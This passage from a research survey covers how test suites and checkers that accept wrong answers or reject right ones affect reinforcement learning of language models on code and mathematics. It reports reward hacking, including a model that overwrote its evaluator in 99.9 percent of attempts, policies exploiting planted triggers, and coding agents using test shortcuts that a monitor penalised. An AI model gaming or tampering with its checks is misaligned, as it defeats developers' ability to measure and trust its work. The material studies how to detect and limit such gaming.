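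A verifier with random errors preferred the worse explanation 14 percent of the time and only weakened learning. A different generous verifier made the same mistake 13 percent of the time, and the policy exploited it. Predicting the type of outcome therefore also required knowing which way the scores were off, not just how often the preferences were wrong. The audit, combined with a short trial run to see how often the reward saturated, predicted the type of outcome across several setups, but the size of the damage did not replicate. Like conditional advantage, the audit requires a trusted way to judge a sample of answers.

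### Using an exact verifier some of the time

A developer who has a better but more expensive verifier could use it for part of the training. Egashira and colleagues tested this by replacing the flawed checker with an exact one on some steps. For errors that had caused a plateau, exact rewards on one step in ten turned most of the plateau into a delay. For the "python" error, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, and preventing it took exact rewards on every other step.

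In most cases, the policy kept using the trigger and the flawed checker's FPR still rose to nearly 100 percent, but the policy learned to combine the trigger with correct working. Every answer then passed the flawed checker and had an advantage of zero, so the policy learned only from the steps with exact rewards. Zero advantage probably also explains why preventing collapse requires exact rewards so much more often. If the policy answers only 0.6 percent of questions correctly, about 98 percent of groups of four contain no correct answer, and even an exact verifier gives those groups no signal. Exact rewards therefore have to be used before the policy's accuracy falls that low.

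Another option is to check some accepted answers at every step. Moya and colleagues tried this with Qwen2-0.5B on a task of replacing each digit in a sequence. Their verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two places. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct answers, copied hints and rejected answers. After GRPO, 99.4 percent of the model's answers passed the verifier, but 2.2 percent were correct.

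The remedy audits randomly chosen accepted answers with an exact check. It then adds a correction that makes the wrong answers it finds less likely, after removing any part of the correction that would slow the rise in the acceptance rate. When every accepted answer was audited, 97.2 percent of the final answers were correct, compared with 95.2 percent when a quarter were audited. Unlike alternation, this method penalizes the rewarded mistake directly, but nobody has compared the two on the same task.

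Both remedies add information that the flawed verifier lacks. Moya and colleagues prove that such information is necessary in general. If two definitions of correctness agree with everything the verifier has rejected, training produces the same rewards and policy outputs under both, so a monitor with access only to those cannot identify which accepted answers are wrong. For code, the extra information could come from running a larger test suite on some of the accepted programs, although that suite may have gaps too.

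### How far the results apply to code

The arithmetic experiments show that errors with similar initial rates can have very different effects. They are weaker evidence for how often each outcome occurs in code training, because the planted triggers worked on every question. A policy that discovered a trigger could use it everywhere, and each use reinforced the behavior. But many gaps in a test suite can be exploited on only one task. For example, starting the search for the largest number from zero earns no reward on a task about leap years.

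Some flaws in code rewards do extend across tasks. In the Lua experiment described earlier, printing a fixed string earned partial credit on any problem. Gupta and Joshi report a more severe case where Phi-4-mini could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. It eventually did so in 99.9 percent of its attempts, and its pass@1 on LeetCode problems was 1.2 percent. This collapse came from the model's access to the evaluator rather than from a mistaken test.

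The logic task in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) more closely resembles an incomplete test suite. The model is given descriptions of trains, each labeled eastbound or westbound, and has to find a rule such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The verifier checks only whether the rule gives the right labels for those trains, so a model can pass by listing which trains go east, much as a program can pass known tests by storing their expected outputs. The team trained two copies of a model in the same way except for the verifier. One copy used the ordinary verifier, and the other used a stricter one that renamed the trains before checking the rule, which made memorized lists fail. With the ordinary verifier, a gap between the reward and true performance opened midway through training and kept growing. With the stricter one, the gap stayed close to zero.

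The shortcut was available because the prompt contained everything the verifier would check. Code trainers usually hide at least some tests, so a policy can't copy all the expected outputs. It could still learn a wrong program for a specific task by trial and error if that task came up repeatedly. The arithmetic design prevented this by using each question only once. Programs that handle common inputs but miss rare ones are also more like near misses than invented Python output, so a plateau seems more likely than a collapse when the policy exploits a suite's gaps. Even a plateau requires the policy to find those gaps more and more often, but *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) found that the amount of reward given to wrong programs stayed flat during training on a real Python suite.

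## Training on a real test suite that accepts wrong programs

In most of the experiments so far, researchers added errors to the reward deliberately. A real test suite has gaps that its writers left, and a policy may find these easier or harder to exploit than added errors. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang) compares models trained on real Python tests with models trained on much stricter tests for the same tasks.

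Zhang preregistered the main analyses by fixing the questions, methods and thresholds in writing before seeing the results. The other analyses are exploratory. They can reveal real effects, but someone who divides the data in enough ways will also find differences due to chance.

### Two test suites for the same tasks

The tasks come from MBPP, the set of basic exercises on which Plesner and colleagues found a high tolerance for randomly flipped results. Each task has about three original tests, and an extension called MBPP+ adds about 105 more. One group of models was rewarded for passing the original tests, and the other for passing the extra ones. The gaps in the original tests are persistent errors, unlike the random flips.

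Everything else was the same in both arms. Zhang trained the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct, on 250 tasks for 400 steps, using GRPO with eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty. Each arm was run with five random seeds. After a further preregistration, Zhang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct.

Zhang evaluated the models on 128 other MBPP tasks and 164 tasks from HumanEval+, another collection of short Python exercises. Each model wrote eight programs per task, and Zhang scored all of them with the extra tests, regardless of which suite had supplied the reward in training.

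### Finding the gaps before training

Before training, Zhang checked where the original tests were weak by having the untrained model write 16 programs for each task and running them on both suites. A task's leak rate is the share of programs passing the original tests that then fail the extra ones. If ten programs pass the original tests and four of those fail the extra ones, the leak rate is 40 percent. Unlike the FPR, the leak rate directly measures how much of the reward goes to programs that a stricter suite would reject.

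Across all tasks, 15.3 percent of the passing programs failed the extra tests. In about two thirds of the tasks, none of the passing programs failed them.

Zhang predicted in a preregistration that the tasks that leaked before training would also leak during it, and they did. The rank correlation between a task's leak rate before training and the share of its rewards that went to apparent false positives during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean an identical ordering, and 0.79 after controlling for task difficulty. On the 77 tasks where the audit had found a leak, 45.9 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1 percent on the other 173 tasks.

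A developer could therefore find most of the problem by sampling 16 programs per task. Zhang estimates that repairing the tests for 18 tasks would remove about half of the apparent false positives. But 16 programs are too few to reliably detect tests that only occasionally accept wrong programs. If 5 percent of a task's passing programs are wrong, a sample of 14 passing programs has a 49 percent chance of containing no wrong ones. Programs written during training later revealed false positives in 74 tasks where the sample had shown none, although these added almost nothing to the total.

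### A small difference on held-out tasks

The main preregistered question was whether training on the original, weaker tests reduces performance on new tasks. Zhang decided in advance to count these tests as not meaningfully worse if the data ruled out a loss of 1.5 percentage points or more.

The models trained on the extra tests finished 0.20 points ahead on average. The one-sided 95 percent upper bound on the gap was 0.75 points, half the 1.5-point margin. Five other ways of calculating the bound gave values from 0.70 to 1.07 points, also below the margin, so the conclusion is the same under all six methods.

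The training rewards differed much more. Models in the original-test arm received 8.37 points more reward than those in the other arm, because their tests accepted programs that the extra tests would have rejected. A developer who compared the two runs by training reward would pick the one with the weaker tests, even though it did no better on new tasks.

The bound is less reassuring when compared with how much the models learned. Both arms improved by 2.3 to 2.9 points on the held-out MBPP tasks and by 1.6 to 1.7 points on HumanEval+, or about 2 points overall. A loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of that gain, and 1.5 points would be about three quarters. The result shows that any loss from the weaker tests was small in absolute terms over this run, but it does not rule out an effect on learning.

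The earlier theory of random errors predicts a loss too small for this experiment to detect. In the original-test arm, about half of all programs passed both suites, and about 15 percent of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests. These figures imply an FPR of roughly a fifth. If the errors were random, the model would learn at about 80 percent of the speed it would with error-free rewards, which would reduce a 2-point gain by around 0.4 points. According to Zhang, five runs per arm cannot reliably detect gaps between about 0.2 and 1.5 points.

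An average can also hide a loss on particular tasks. In an exploratory analysis, Zhang found that the extra-test arm scored 1.60 points higher (interval 0.37 to 2.82) on the 47 held-out MBPP tasks whose original tests leaked. The arms scored nearly the same on the other 81 MBPP tasks. The 1.60-point difference on those 47 tasks adds only 0.26 points to the average over all 292.

That pattern is not well established. Five tasks account for 60 percent of the gap, and the DeepSeek model differed by 1.39 points in the opposite direction. For Llama, the interval on the held-out MBPP tasks was too wide to rule out a loss of 1.5 points.

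### How many of the accepted programs were really wrong

A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones may still be correct, because the extra tests contain errors too. Zhang first planned to check only a sample of such programs. In the first check, 8 of 24 verdicts depended on peculiarities of the test suites. In the second check, closer examination overturned 6 of 20 verdicts that a program was wrong. Zhang then wrote explicit rules and applied them to all 2,821 apparent false positives from the main model.

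Several tasks illustrate the faults that the rules had to exclude:

- One task asks for the longest run of capital letters. The reference solution has a bug, so for "Aaa" the extra tests demand 0 instead of 1. Of the task's 102 extra tests, 48 expect answers that a correct program does not give.
- Another task requires a whole number as input, but three of its extra tests supply decimals such as 1000000.0. All 97 apparent false positives on this task were the fault of the tests.
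- A third task asks whether brackets are balanced and does not say what to do with an empty string. Of 81 apparent false positives, 60 failed only the test for that case.

After these exclusions, 1,342 of the 2,821 programs, or 47.57 percent, were verifiably wrong. The 95 percent interval is wide, from 36.4 to 60.5 percent, because the cases cluster in certain tasks. The analysis is exploratory, and the estimate depended heavily on the exclusion rules. It fell from 68.84 to 59.91 and then 47.57 percent as Zhang identified more faults in the extra tests. Each new rule could only lower the figure, so another round of exclusions might have lowered it again.

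A few badly tested tasks account for much of the doubt about whether the apparent false positives were really wrong. Zhang calculated the share of apparent false positives that contained real bugs on each leaking task, and these shares averaged 81 percent.

Because of these faults, a correct program for the capital-letter task could never earn a reward in the extra-test arm. The experiment therefore compares a suite that accepts too many wrong programs with one that accepts fewer but also rejects some correct ones. A perfect verifier might have produced a larger gap than 0.20 points.

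The table compares the three models. The "leaking tasks" row shows how much the share of rewards that went to apparent false positives differed between leaking tasks and other tasks.

| Result | Qwen 1.5B | DeepSeek 1.3B | Llama 1B | Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between leaks before and during training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 | Preregistered |
| Leaking tasks, extra share of false rewards | 43.8 points | 45.6 points | 34.4 points | Preregistered |
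| Apparent false positives verified as wrong | 47.6% | 45.4% | 62.8% | Exploratory |
| Groups with any pass in which every pass is an apparent false positive | 11.9% | 13.7% | 13.9% | Exploratory |

Zhang audited Llama's programs less thoroughly, so its higher figure of 62.8 percent is not evidence that it wrote more bugs that the tests missed. The preregistration for the replications set a minimum of 10 percent verified wrong code for the DeepSeek model, and the model easily exceeded it.

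Reading the code can reveal errors that the original tests miss. Zhang had DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a much larger model, judge correct and verified wrong programs from the two replication models without running them. Given one program of each kind, it rated the correct one as more likely to pass about 89 percent of the time, compared with 62 percent for programs it had written itself. The drop suggests that a stronger policy's mistakes may be harder to find this way, but it does not show that the model is biased toward its own work, because the two sets of programs differ.

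### Why the reward does not separate right from wrong

GRPO gives every passing program in a group the same advantage, so wrong programs that pass become more likely along with the correct ones. When a group contains both, the update still makes correct programs more likely relative to those that fail. The harm is greater when no correct program in the group passes, because the update then reinforces only wrong programs.

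In 12 to 14 percent of groups with at least one pass, every passing program failed the extra tests. The share in which every passing program was wrong must be lower, because some of those programs were correct and the extra tests rejected them.

Most of these groups probably came from the worst tasks, where every passing program in the audit had failed the extra tests. About 77 percent of the groups on those tasks had both passes and failures, so they produced updates. Only 14.9 percent of these mixed groups contained a program that passed both suites, compared with 98.8 percent on tasks with no leak. The updates therefore regularly pushed the policy toward writing more programs that passed the training tests but failed the extra ones.

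### Selecting old errors or learning new ones

A policy could earn rewards for wrong programs in two ways. In learned exploitation, it learns to write programs that pass through gaps in the tests, and does so more often as training continues. In selection, it already makes certain mistakes before training, and the tests fail to filter them out. Under exploitation, false positives should make up a growing share of the rewards, as they did when a planted error made an arithmetic checker accept near misses.

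Zhang found no clear growth in the share of rewarded programs that were apparent false positives. The share was 14.5 percent in the first quarter of training and 15.2 percent in the last, a difference well within the uncertainty. It was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for the DeepSeek model. Groups in which every passing program was wrong did not become more common, and largely the same tasks accepted wrong programs early and late in training.

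The share of false passes stayed constant, so wrong programs did not become more common relative to correct ones among the programs that passed. Training may still have reinforced wrong programs. If a policy passes more often and the share of false passes stays at 15 percent, it also writes more wrong programs that pass.

The three untrained models were already producing the wrong outputs that the weak tests later rewarded. Zhang found this by sampling new programs from them on 11 tasks with persistent leaks. On 9 of the 11 tasks, the task's typical output was at least as common before training as after, among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Two other ways of counting gave 7 and 10 tasks.

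This check supports selection, but less strongly than it appears to. Few kinds of program pass a task's original tests but fail its extra ones, so those that do are likely to give similar outputs before and after training. Also, in one of the 11 tasks, the one with decimal inputs, the extra tests were at fault. For that task, the check shows only that the untrained models could already write correct code that those tests reject.

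Other evidence also suggests that the models did not learn to exploit errors in the tests. All 55 verified wrong programs on the task with the largest persistent leak were different, whereas a policy that had settled on a trick would probably have repeated the same program. A search through all three models' false positives found no signs of deliberate attempts to fool the tests. Zhang also compared how much training had raised the probability of false positives and of correct programs matched by length, and found no detectable difference in the two models whose final versions were still available.

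One likely reason is that each gap in the tests was specific to one task, unlike the planted triggers in the arithmetic experiment. Getting a wrong program past the bracket tests did not teach the policy how to pass the tests for other tasks.

### Twice as many steps

Exploitation might take longer than 400 steps to appear. To test this, Zhang preregistered a second experiment with new 800-step runs of the DeepSeek and Llama models, using three seeds per arm. Exploitation would count as growing only if the share of groups in which every pass was false rose clearly over the run, that share was higher in the second half than in the first, and at least one other measure also indicated growth. None of these conditions was met.

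The share of programs that passed both suites rose during training by about 0.75 points per 100 steps for DeepSeek and 1.26 for Llama, or 6 and 10 points over the full run. Correct programs therefore became more common, and wrong ones did not receive a larger share of the rewards.

The evidence is stronger for the DeepSeek model, whose runs had an 80 percent chance of revealing a rise of 0.43 points per 100 steps. For Llama, a rise of 4 points over the whole run would have gone undetected about 63 percent of the time. Both models trained on the same 250 tasks as before, so the longer runs do not show what would happen on other tasks.

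The biggest open question is whether the results hold at larger scale. All three models are small, and MBPP solutions are short, so a program has few ways to look right while doing something else. A more capable model might find gaps in the tests that these models never found. The study also depends on one person's judgments about disputed programs, and the same author ran the replications.

### The same comparison on larger programming tasks

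Two teams have since tested stricter rewards and got different results on repository-level tasks, in which a model acts as an agent, reading and editing an existing software project to fix a reported problem.

In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on 512 SWE-Gym tasks. At least 26 percent of the distinct code changes that passed the tests were wrong. One fixed the reported case but ignored an option the function was supposed to support. The researchers turned such failures into 493 new tests covering 143 tasks, then trained the model with and without the new tests, using three seeds per condition.

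The new tests lowered the training reward on those 143 tasks by about 13 points. To see whether the policy had adapted to the new tests, the team also ran them on code from the models trained with the original tests, and the reward fell by almost as much. In the two seeds the team could compare, the models trained with the new tests passed them only 0.4 and 1.8 points more often. As in the MBPP experiment, false positives did not become more common during training. The new tests consistently rejected about 19 percent of the code that passed the original tests in the models trained without the new ones.

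Scores on two held-out benchmarks changed by −0.1 and +1.1 points, which is within the variation between seeds. But these benchmarks also have tests that accept wrong code, so we cannot tell from their scores whether a model has started to write fewer false positives. The MBPP experiment avoids much of this problem by scoring both arms with the stricter suite. The new tests were also only a modest improvement, since they caught just a quarter of the false positives in a sample of passing code.

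In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected tasks on which a plausible but wrong solution earned full reward, and strengthened the tests for 4,889 of them. They then trained two copies of Qwen3.5-4B on the same tasks, one with the old tests and one with the new. The model trained on the new tests scored higher on the benchmark SWE-bench Verified at every checkpoint they compared. It reached 59.1 percent after 200 steps, while the other model scored no higher than 55.5 percent in 350 steps.

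This is the clearest sign that loose tests can reduce how much a model learns, but most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* are based on single runs. In the SWE-Gym study, runs that differed only in their random seed had scores with a standard deviation of 1 to 4 points, depending on the benchmark and training data. The lead at every checkpoint is weaker evidence than it seems, because successive checkpoints come from the same two runs.

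If the effect is real, it may be partly because every task in this comparison had loose tests, whereas 77 of 250 did in the MBPP audit. The training method may have added to the harm. Liu and colleagues permanently removed a task once all eight attempts in a group had passed. By step 250, this had removed 40.9 percent of the tasks under the old tests and 29.0 percent under the new ones, a difference of about 580 tasks. Wrong solutions that passed the old tests probably caused some tasks to be removed before the policy had learned to solve them correctly.

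## Whether accepting wrong code does more harm than rejecting correct code

Developers often treat false positives as the more serious error. Gupta and Joshi give the usual reason, that a false negative removes part of the learning signal while a false positive rewards wrong behavior. They also report, as a general finding, that false positives do more harm at the same J, but this rests on the two runs by Rad and colleagues at J = 0.3, in which the model trained with false positives finished 1.4 points behind the one trained with false negatives. Both models initially solved only about one problem in eight, and easier problems might give a different result.

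A false negative removes information and also makes a correct program less likely after the update, because GRPO gives the rejected program the same negative advantage as a wrong one. If false positives are worse, the reason must be what happens when the policy writes the same kinds of program again.

### How each error changes as the policy learns

Suppose half of the policy's programs for a task are correct. A strict test suite rejects every wrong program but also one common correct approach, so 80 percent of correct programs fail. A lenient suite accepts every correct program but misses one common bug, so 80 percent of wrong programs pass. J is 0.2 for both suites. The table applies the replicator equation to one small update and treats each row as a single type of program. The last column is in arbitrary units.

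| Suite | Kind of program | Share | Advantage | Change in share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Correct, passes | 10% | +3.00 | +4.1 |
| Strict | Correct, fails | 40% | −0.33 | −1.1 |
| Strict | Wrong, fails | 50% | −0.33 | −3.0 |
| Lenient | Correct, passes | 50% | +0.33 | +3.0 |
| Lenient | Wrong, passes | 40% | +0.33 | +1.1 |
| Lenient | Wrong, fails | 10% | −3.00 | −4.1 |

At first, the total share of correct programs rises equally fast with both suites, by 3.0 units. With the strict suite, the correct approach that passes displaces the correct one that fails, so the FNR falls and J rises toward 1. With the lenient suite, the missed bug spreads while other wrong programs disappear, so the FPR rises toward 100 percent and J falls toward 0. Soon nearly every program passes, so most groups produce no signal and learning becomes very slow while many programs still contain the bug.

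In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), Egashira and colleagues planted errors in the checker for arithmetic problems. Their models learned to avoid a format that the checker wrongly rejected and to settle for nearly correct answers that it accepted.

Rejecting correct code can also hurt performance on other tasks. If the tests for one task wrongly reject a useful algorithm, the policy may use that algorithm less on tasks where it would have passed.

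### When no correct program passes

The policy can switch to an accepted correct program only if it sometimes writes one. If 1 percent of its programs are both accepted and correct, about 8 percent of groups of eight contain at least one, and if 0.1 percent are, fewer than 1 percent of groups do.

If the tests reject every correct program, sampling more programs doesn't help. The model either learns nothing from the task or is rewarded for making the same mistake as the tests, as with the suite that expects 366 days for the year 1900. In a group of seven correct programs and one that treats every fourth year as a leap year, the wrong program gets an advantage of +2.65 and each correct one gets −0.38.

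A wrong test can therefore do more harm than a missing one. If the suite had no test for 1900, all eight programs would pass and the update would be zero. With the wrong test, every update computed from both correct and incorrect programs favors the mistake. Counting this only as a false negative is incomplete, because the same test also produces a false positive, and the two errors reinforce each other.

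### Difficulty can reverse the ranking

Even when errors are random, which kind does more harm depends on how often the policy solves the task. In the noise model of El Mansouri and colleagues, at a 5 percent success rate, an FPR of 20 percent leaves GRPO with 0.41 of its clean gradient, while an FNR of 20 percent leaves it with 0.89. At a 95 percent success rate, the two figures swap. These figures are calculated from the model rather than measured.

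False positives matter more on hard tasks because many groups contain no correct program. At a 5 percent success rate, 66 percent of groups of eight have none. With an FPR of 20 percent, a wrong program passes in most of these groups, so in 55 percent of all groups the update rewards only wrong programs. With an FNR of 20 percent and no false positives, the share of groups in which a correct program passes falls only from 34 to 28 percent.

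At a 95 percent success rate, the problem is reversed. With a false negative rate of 20 percent, there are 55 percent of groups in which every program is correct but at least one fails the tests, so the update penalizes correct code.

Which error does more harm can therefore change during a run. When a policy starts on hard problems, false positives do more harm at first, and false negatives do more once it solves most of the problems. Many developers drop problems that the policy has mastered, which keeps training in the range where false positives do more harm.

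### Two experiments with faulty competition problems

*AceReason-Nemotron* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Nvidia, gives the most direct comparison of the two errors in real test suites. The team trained models with 7 billion and 14 billion parameters, first on mathematics and then on competition programming, starting from versions of Qwen2.5 that DeepSeek had trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

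The team tried to remove both kinds of error from its programming data. Its software compared a program's output with only one expected answer, so the team dropped problems with several valid outputs to avoid false negatives. It chose tests with tricky edge cases and the largest inputs allowed to avoid false positives. It also dropped every problem that DeepSeek-R1 failed in all eight attempts, which left 8,520 problems. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test within the time limit and 0 otherwise. Training used GRPO with 8 to 16 rollouts per problem and no KL penalty.

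On the filtered data, the programming stage raised the smaller model's LiveCodeBench score from 44.4 to 51.8 percent and the larger model's from 58.6 to 61.1 percent. Chen and colleagues then put faulty problems back into the training data in two experiments.

| Problems added | What happened to test accuracy | Proposed explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The official solution failed the tests, or nobody could confirm that the tests were right | It leveled off early and stopped improving | The model gave up correct algorithms that it needed for similar test problems |
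| Weak tests accepted some incorrect solutions | It fell suddenly partway through training | The model learned to ignore edge cases or to use slow brute-force methods |

For the experiment with weak tests, the team used unfiltered problems from sources such as the training set of DeepCoder, another code model. DeepCoder's developers had selected the tests in that set for strength, but Chen and colleagues found incorrect solutions that passed all of them and failed the official tests.

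A sudden fall is worse than an early plateau, so the results seem to support the common claim. However, the team did not match the error rates in the two experiments, and it did not report how many problems it added or how often their tests were wrong. Many weak tests could easily do more harm than a few incorrect ones.

The added problems also differed from the original ones in more than their tests. They may have been easier, harder or less clearly written, and training on them left less time for the clean problems. The two kinds of error were not fully separate either, since tests that nobody could confirm may have been weak as well as wrong, and the unfiltered problems may have included some with incorrect expected outputs. Separating the effects would require training on the same problems with different tests, as Zhang did with MBPP.

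Chen and colleagues offer their explanations as hypotheses and do not report checking whether the models had abandoned good algorithms or adopted brute force. They could have checked this fairly easily by comparing the programs' running times before and after the drop, or by looking for correct methods that disappeared from the models' answers. Without such a check, an unstable training run could also explain the sudden drop, especially since the programming stage used a learning rate five times that of the mathematics stage.

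### Why weak tests did less damage on MBPP

In Zhang's experiment on MBPP, weak tests inflated the reward but had little measurable effect on held-out accuracy. Several differences between the experiments could explain why Chen and colleagues saw accuracy fall sharply.

The most plausible explanation is that competition problems let a policy reuse the same mistake. Many of them have an obvious brute-force solution and a faster one that is harder to find. If the tests contain only small inputs, brute force passes on many problems, and each reward strengthens a general tendency to use it, much as the planted triggers strengthened a general tendency in the arithmetic experiments. MBPP consists of basic exercises, in which speed probably matters less, and most of its gaps were specific to one task.

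The difficulty of the problems may have added to the damage. In the first part of the programming stage, the larger model trained on problems that DeepSeek-R1 had failed in up to seven of eight attempts. On such problems, many groups would contain no correct program, so any program that a weak test rewarded in those groups would be wrong.

Chen and colleagues also trained much larger models than Zhang did, continued until performance stopped changing, and allowed answers of up to 32,768 tokens. Zhang's models had 1 billion to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for at most 800 steps. A more capable model can try more approaches, including wrong ones that pass the tests, and a longer run gives a rare mistake more time to become common. But size alone is not enough to cause a collapse, since the 9-billion-parameter agent trained on SWE-Gym did not produce a growing share of false positives either.

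The tests may also have differed in strength. Zhang measured the gaps in the MBPP tests and found none on about two thirds of the tasks, so most of the reward was still sound. Nobody has published a similar measurement for the problems in the Nvidia experiment. The original MBPP tests also had little improvement to reduce, since training raised held-out accuracy by only about 2 points in either case. In the Nvidia experiment, the programming stage alone raised the smaller model's accuracy on competition problems by more than 7 points, so test errors could have caused a larger loss.

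### The cost of false negatives in mathematics

Research on mathematics shows that false negatives can be harmful even when the policy has some freedom to change its answers. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 answers that a widely used rule-based checker had rejected. Two language models agreed that 38.5 percent of them were correct, and a manual check of a sample of 200 of these confirmed 199. The most common causes of these wrong rejections were words in the answer, unusual formatting and differences in notation.

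This figure is the share of rejected answers that were correct, so it measures how much of the negative signal was wrong. The FNR is instead the share of correct answers that were rejected. Early in training, the checker rejected every answer in 50 percent of groups, while the language models rejected every answer in 35 percent. Under GRPO, the policy therefore learned nothing from 15 percent of the problems, even though it had solved each of them at least once.

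The policy did not learn to avoid these rejections, and false negatives still made up about 20 percent of all attempts on average. This may be partly because the answer key often caused them. If the stored answer is a phrase, a policy can't avoid the mismatch by choosing a different number format.

To recover correct answers that the rule-based checker rejected, Xu and colleagues trained TinyV, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks each rejected answer. This increased the resources needed for training by 6 percent. They then trained two 7-billion-parameter models with and without TinyV, using 5,000 questions known to produce false negatives. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

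| Model and checker | HardVerify-Math | MATH | AMC | Olympiad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules only | 58.6 | 72.4 | 44.6 | 31.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, rules and TinyV | 68.7 | 73.4 | 43.4 | 32.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules only | 62.7 | 79.8 | 48.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules and TinyV | 69.1 | 80.8 | 53.0 | 37.0 |

TinyV added an average of 2.6 points for one model and 2.8 for the other across the four benchmarks. Most of that came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 questions that the team chose because their answers are hard to check automatically. The average gains on the other three benchmarks were 0.2 and 1.6 points. The team may have underestimated these gains, because it scored those benchmarks with the rule-based checker, which can reject correct answers there too.

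The experiment shows that removing false negatives can improve training, but it does not show that false negatives are worse than false positives, because it has no matching condition in which the checker accepts wrong answers at a similar rate. TinyV may also accept some wrong answers, and Gupta and Joshi point out that Xu and colleagues do not report how often. The measured gain is therefore the benefit of fewer false negatives minus the harm of any new false positives. Plesner and colleagues say that their results on code do not contradict the TinyV results, because their experiments could not separate the effects of the two errors.

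Mathematics and code also differ in which error is more common. This matters because a mild error can do more total harm than a severe one if it occurs often enough. Gupta and Joshi cite a rule-based mathematics checker with an FNR of 10.4 percent on MATH-500 and no false positives. For code, *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports that public tests rejected 82 to 91 percent of incorrect programs, an FPR of 9 to 18 percent. At those rates, if a policy solves a task 20 percent of the time and the tests reject no correct programs, between 26 and 42 percent of the rewarded programs would be wrong.

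That pattern does not hold for every test suite. Gupta and Joshi also describe an audit of tests that language models had written to repair weak suites. The new tests were defective 61.9 percent of the time and rejected the reference solution. A developer who adds generated tests to catch more wrong programs may therefore replace false positives with false negatives, and some of the tests may reject every correct program.

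### Evidence from repository-level tasks

Both errors appear to do harm in tasks where an agent edits an existing software project. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team used a language model agent to inspect such tasks before training. The agent read the instructions, explored the project and ran commands, then judged whether the instructions were clear and whether the tests matched them. It was less reliable at judging whether the tests matched, which requires working out what they cover.

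The team trained a Qwen-Turbo model with and without this filter. Filtering improved results on two software repair benchmarks, SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-bench Pro, and made little difference on SWE-bench Verified. But a mismatch between instructions and tests can cause either error. Tests of an unrelated function can reject a correct change, and tests that cover only part of a request can accept an incomplete one. The experiment therefore supports removing faulty tasks but does not show which error did more harm.

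A second experiment concerns false positives that the policy obtains by gaming the tests. One shortcut appeared in only 4.3 percent of attempts but passed 72 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for all attempts. Several others passed less often than average. By the replicator argument, training should spread shortcuts that pass more often than average and suppress the others.

The team trained one model with the ordinary test reward and another with a monitor that penalized suspected shortcuts. It then counted a solution as clean if it passed the tests without triggering the monitor. These are the averages over the same three benchmarks:

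| Training | Passed, clean | Passed with a suspected shortcut | All passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test reward only | 40.2% | 28.6% | 68.8% |
| With monitoring | 60.5% | 0.6% | 61.1% |

Without monitoring, clean performance fell sharply late in training while the pass rate stayed high. The Nvidia experiment showed a similar late fall, but here the team could see what had replaced the genuine solutions. The monitored model passed the tests less often overall, so a developer comparing only pass rates would have chosen the unmonitored model, which was worse.

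The size of the improvement is less certain than the table suggests. The same monitor penalized shortcuts during training and classified solutions as clean, so a shortcut it missed would have raised the clean score. A clean pass can also be an ordinary false positive, in which the agent took no shortcut but the tests missed its mistake.

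## Correcting the training objective for known error rates

Random errors shrink the average update without changing its direction, as long as J is positive. A developer who knows the FPR and FNR can undo the shrinkage by changing the rewards. The idea comes from Natarajan and colleagues' work on mislabeled training data. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adapts it to RLVR, as does work by El Mansouri and colleagues.

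### The backward correction

The backward correction replaces the observed reward r with

r̂ = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR) = (r − FPR) / J

Suppose the FPR is 20 percent and the FNR is 30 percent, so that J is 0.5. A pass is then worth (1 − 0.2)/0.5 = 1.6, and a fail is worth (0 − 0.2)/0.5 = −0.4. Correct programs pass 70 percent of the time and wrong ones 20 percent, so their average rewards are

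- correct program: 0.7 × 1.6 + 0.3 × (−0.4) = 1
- wrong program: 0.2 × 1.6 + 0.8 × (−0.4) = 0

These are the rewards a perfect verifier would give. Individual rewards can still be far off, since a correct program that fails gets −0.4. The variance of a correct program's reward is FNR(1 − FNR)/J², which grows quickly as J approaches 0. The last column of the table shows how many verdicts on correct programs are needed to measure their average reward with a standard error of 0.1.

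| FPR | FNR | J | Pass | Fail | Standard deviation, correct program | Verdicts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 1.19 | −0.06 | 0.45 | 20 |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 1.6 | −0.4 | 0.92 | 84 |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 6 | −4 | 5.0 | 2,500 |

Dividing by J enlarges the random variation and the gap between correct and wrong programs by the same factor, so the signal-to-noise ratio is unchanged. The correction restores the size of the average update but does not identify any of the mistaken verdicts.

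### The forward correction

The backward correction requires both error rates, and the FPR is often hard to measure. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a forward correction that uses only the FNR. It multiplies each program's contribution to the update by a weight w:

- if the program passes, w = FNR
- if the program fails, w = FNR − 1

With an FNR of 30 percent, the weight is 0.3 for a program that passes the tests and −0.7 for one that fails. The average weight for a correct program is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × (−0.7) = 0. With an FPR of 20 percent, the average weight for a wrong program is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × (−0.7) = −0.5, which is −J. On average, correct programs contribute nothing to the update, which makes wrong programs less likely.

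Making wrong programs less likely has to make correct ones more likely, because the probabilities add up to 1. To put this in symbols, let G be the gradient of a program's log probability, which is the direction in parameter space that makes the program more likely. Averaged over everything the policy writes, G is zero. Its contributions from correct and wrong programs therefore cancel, and

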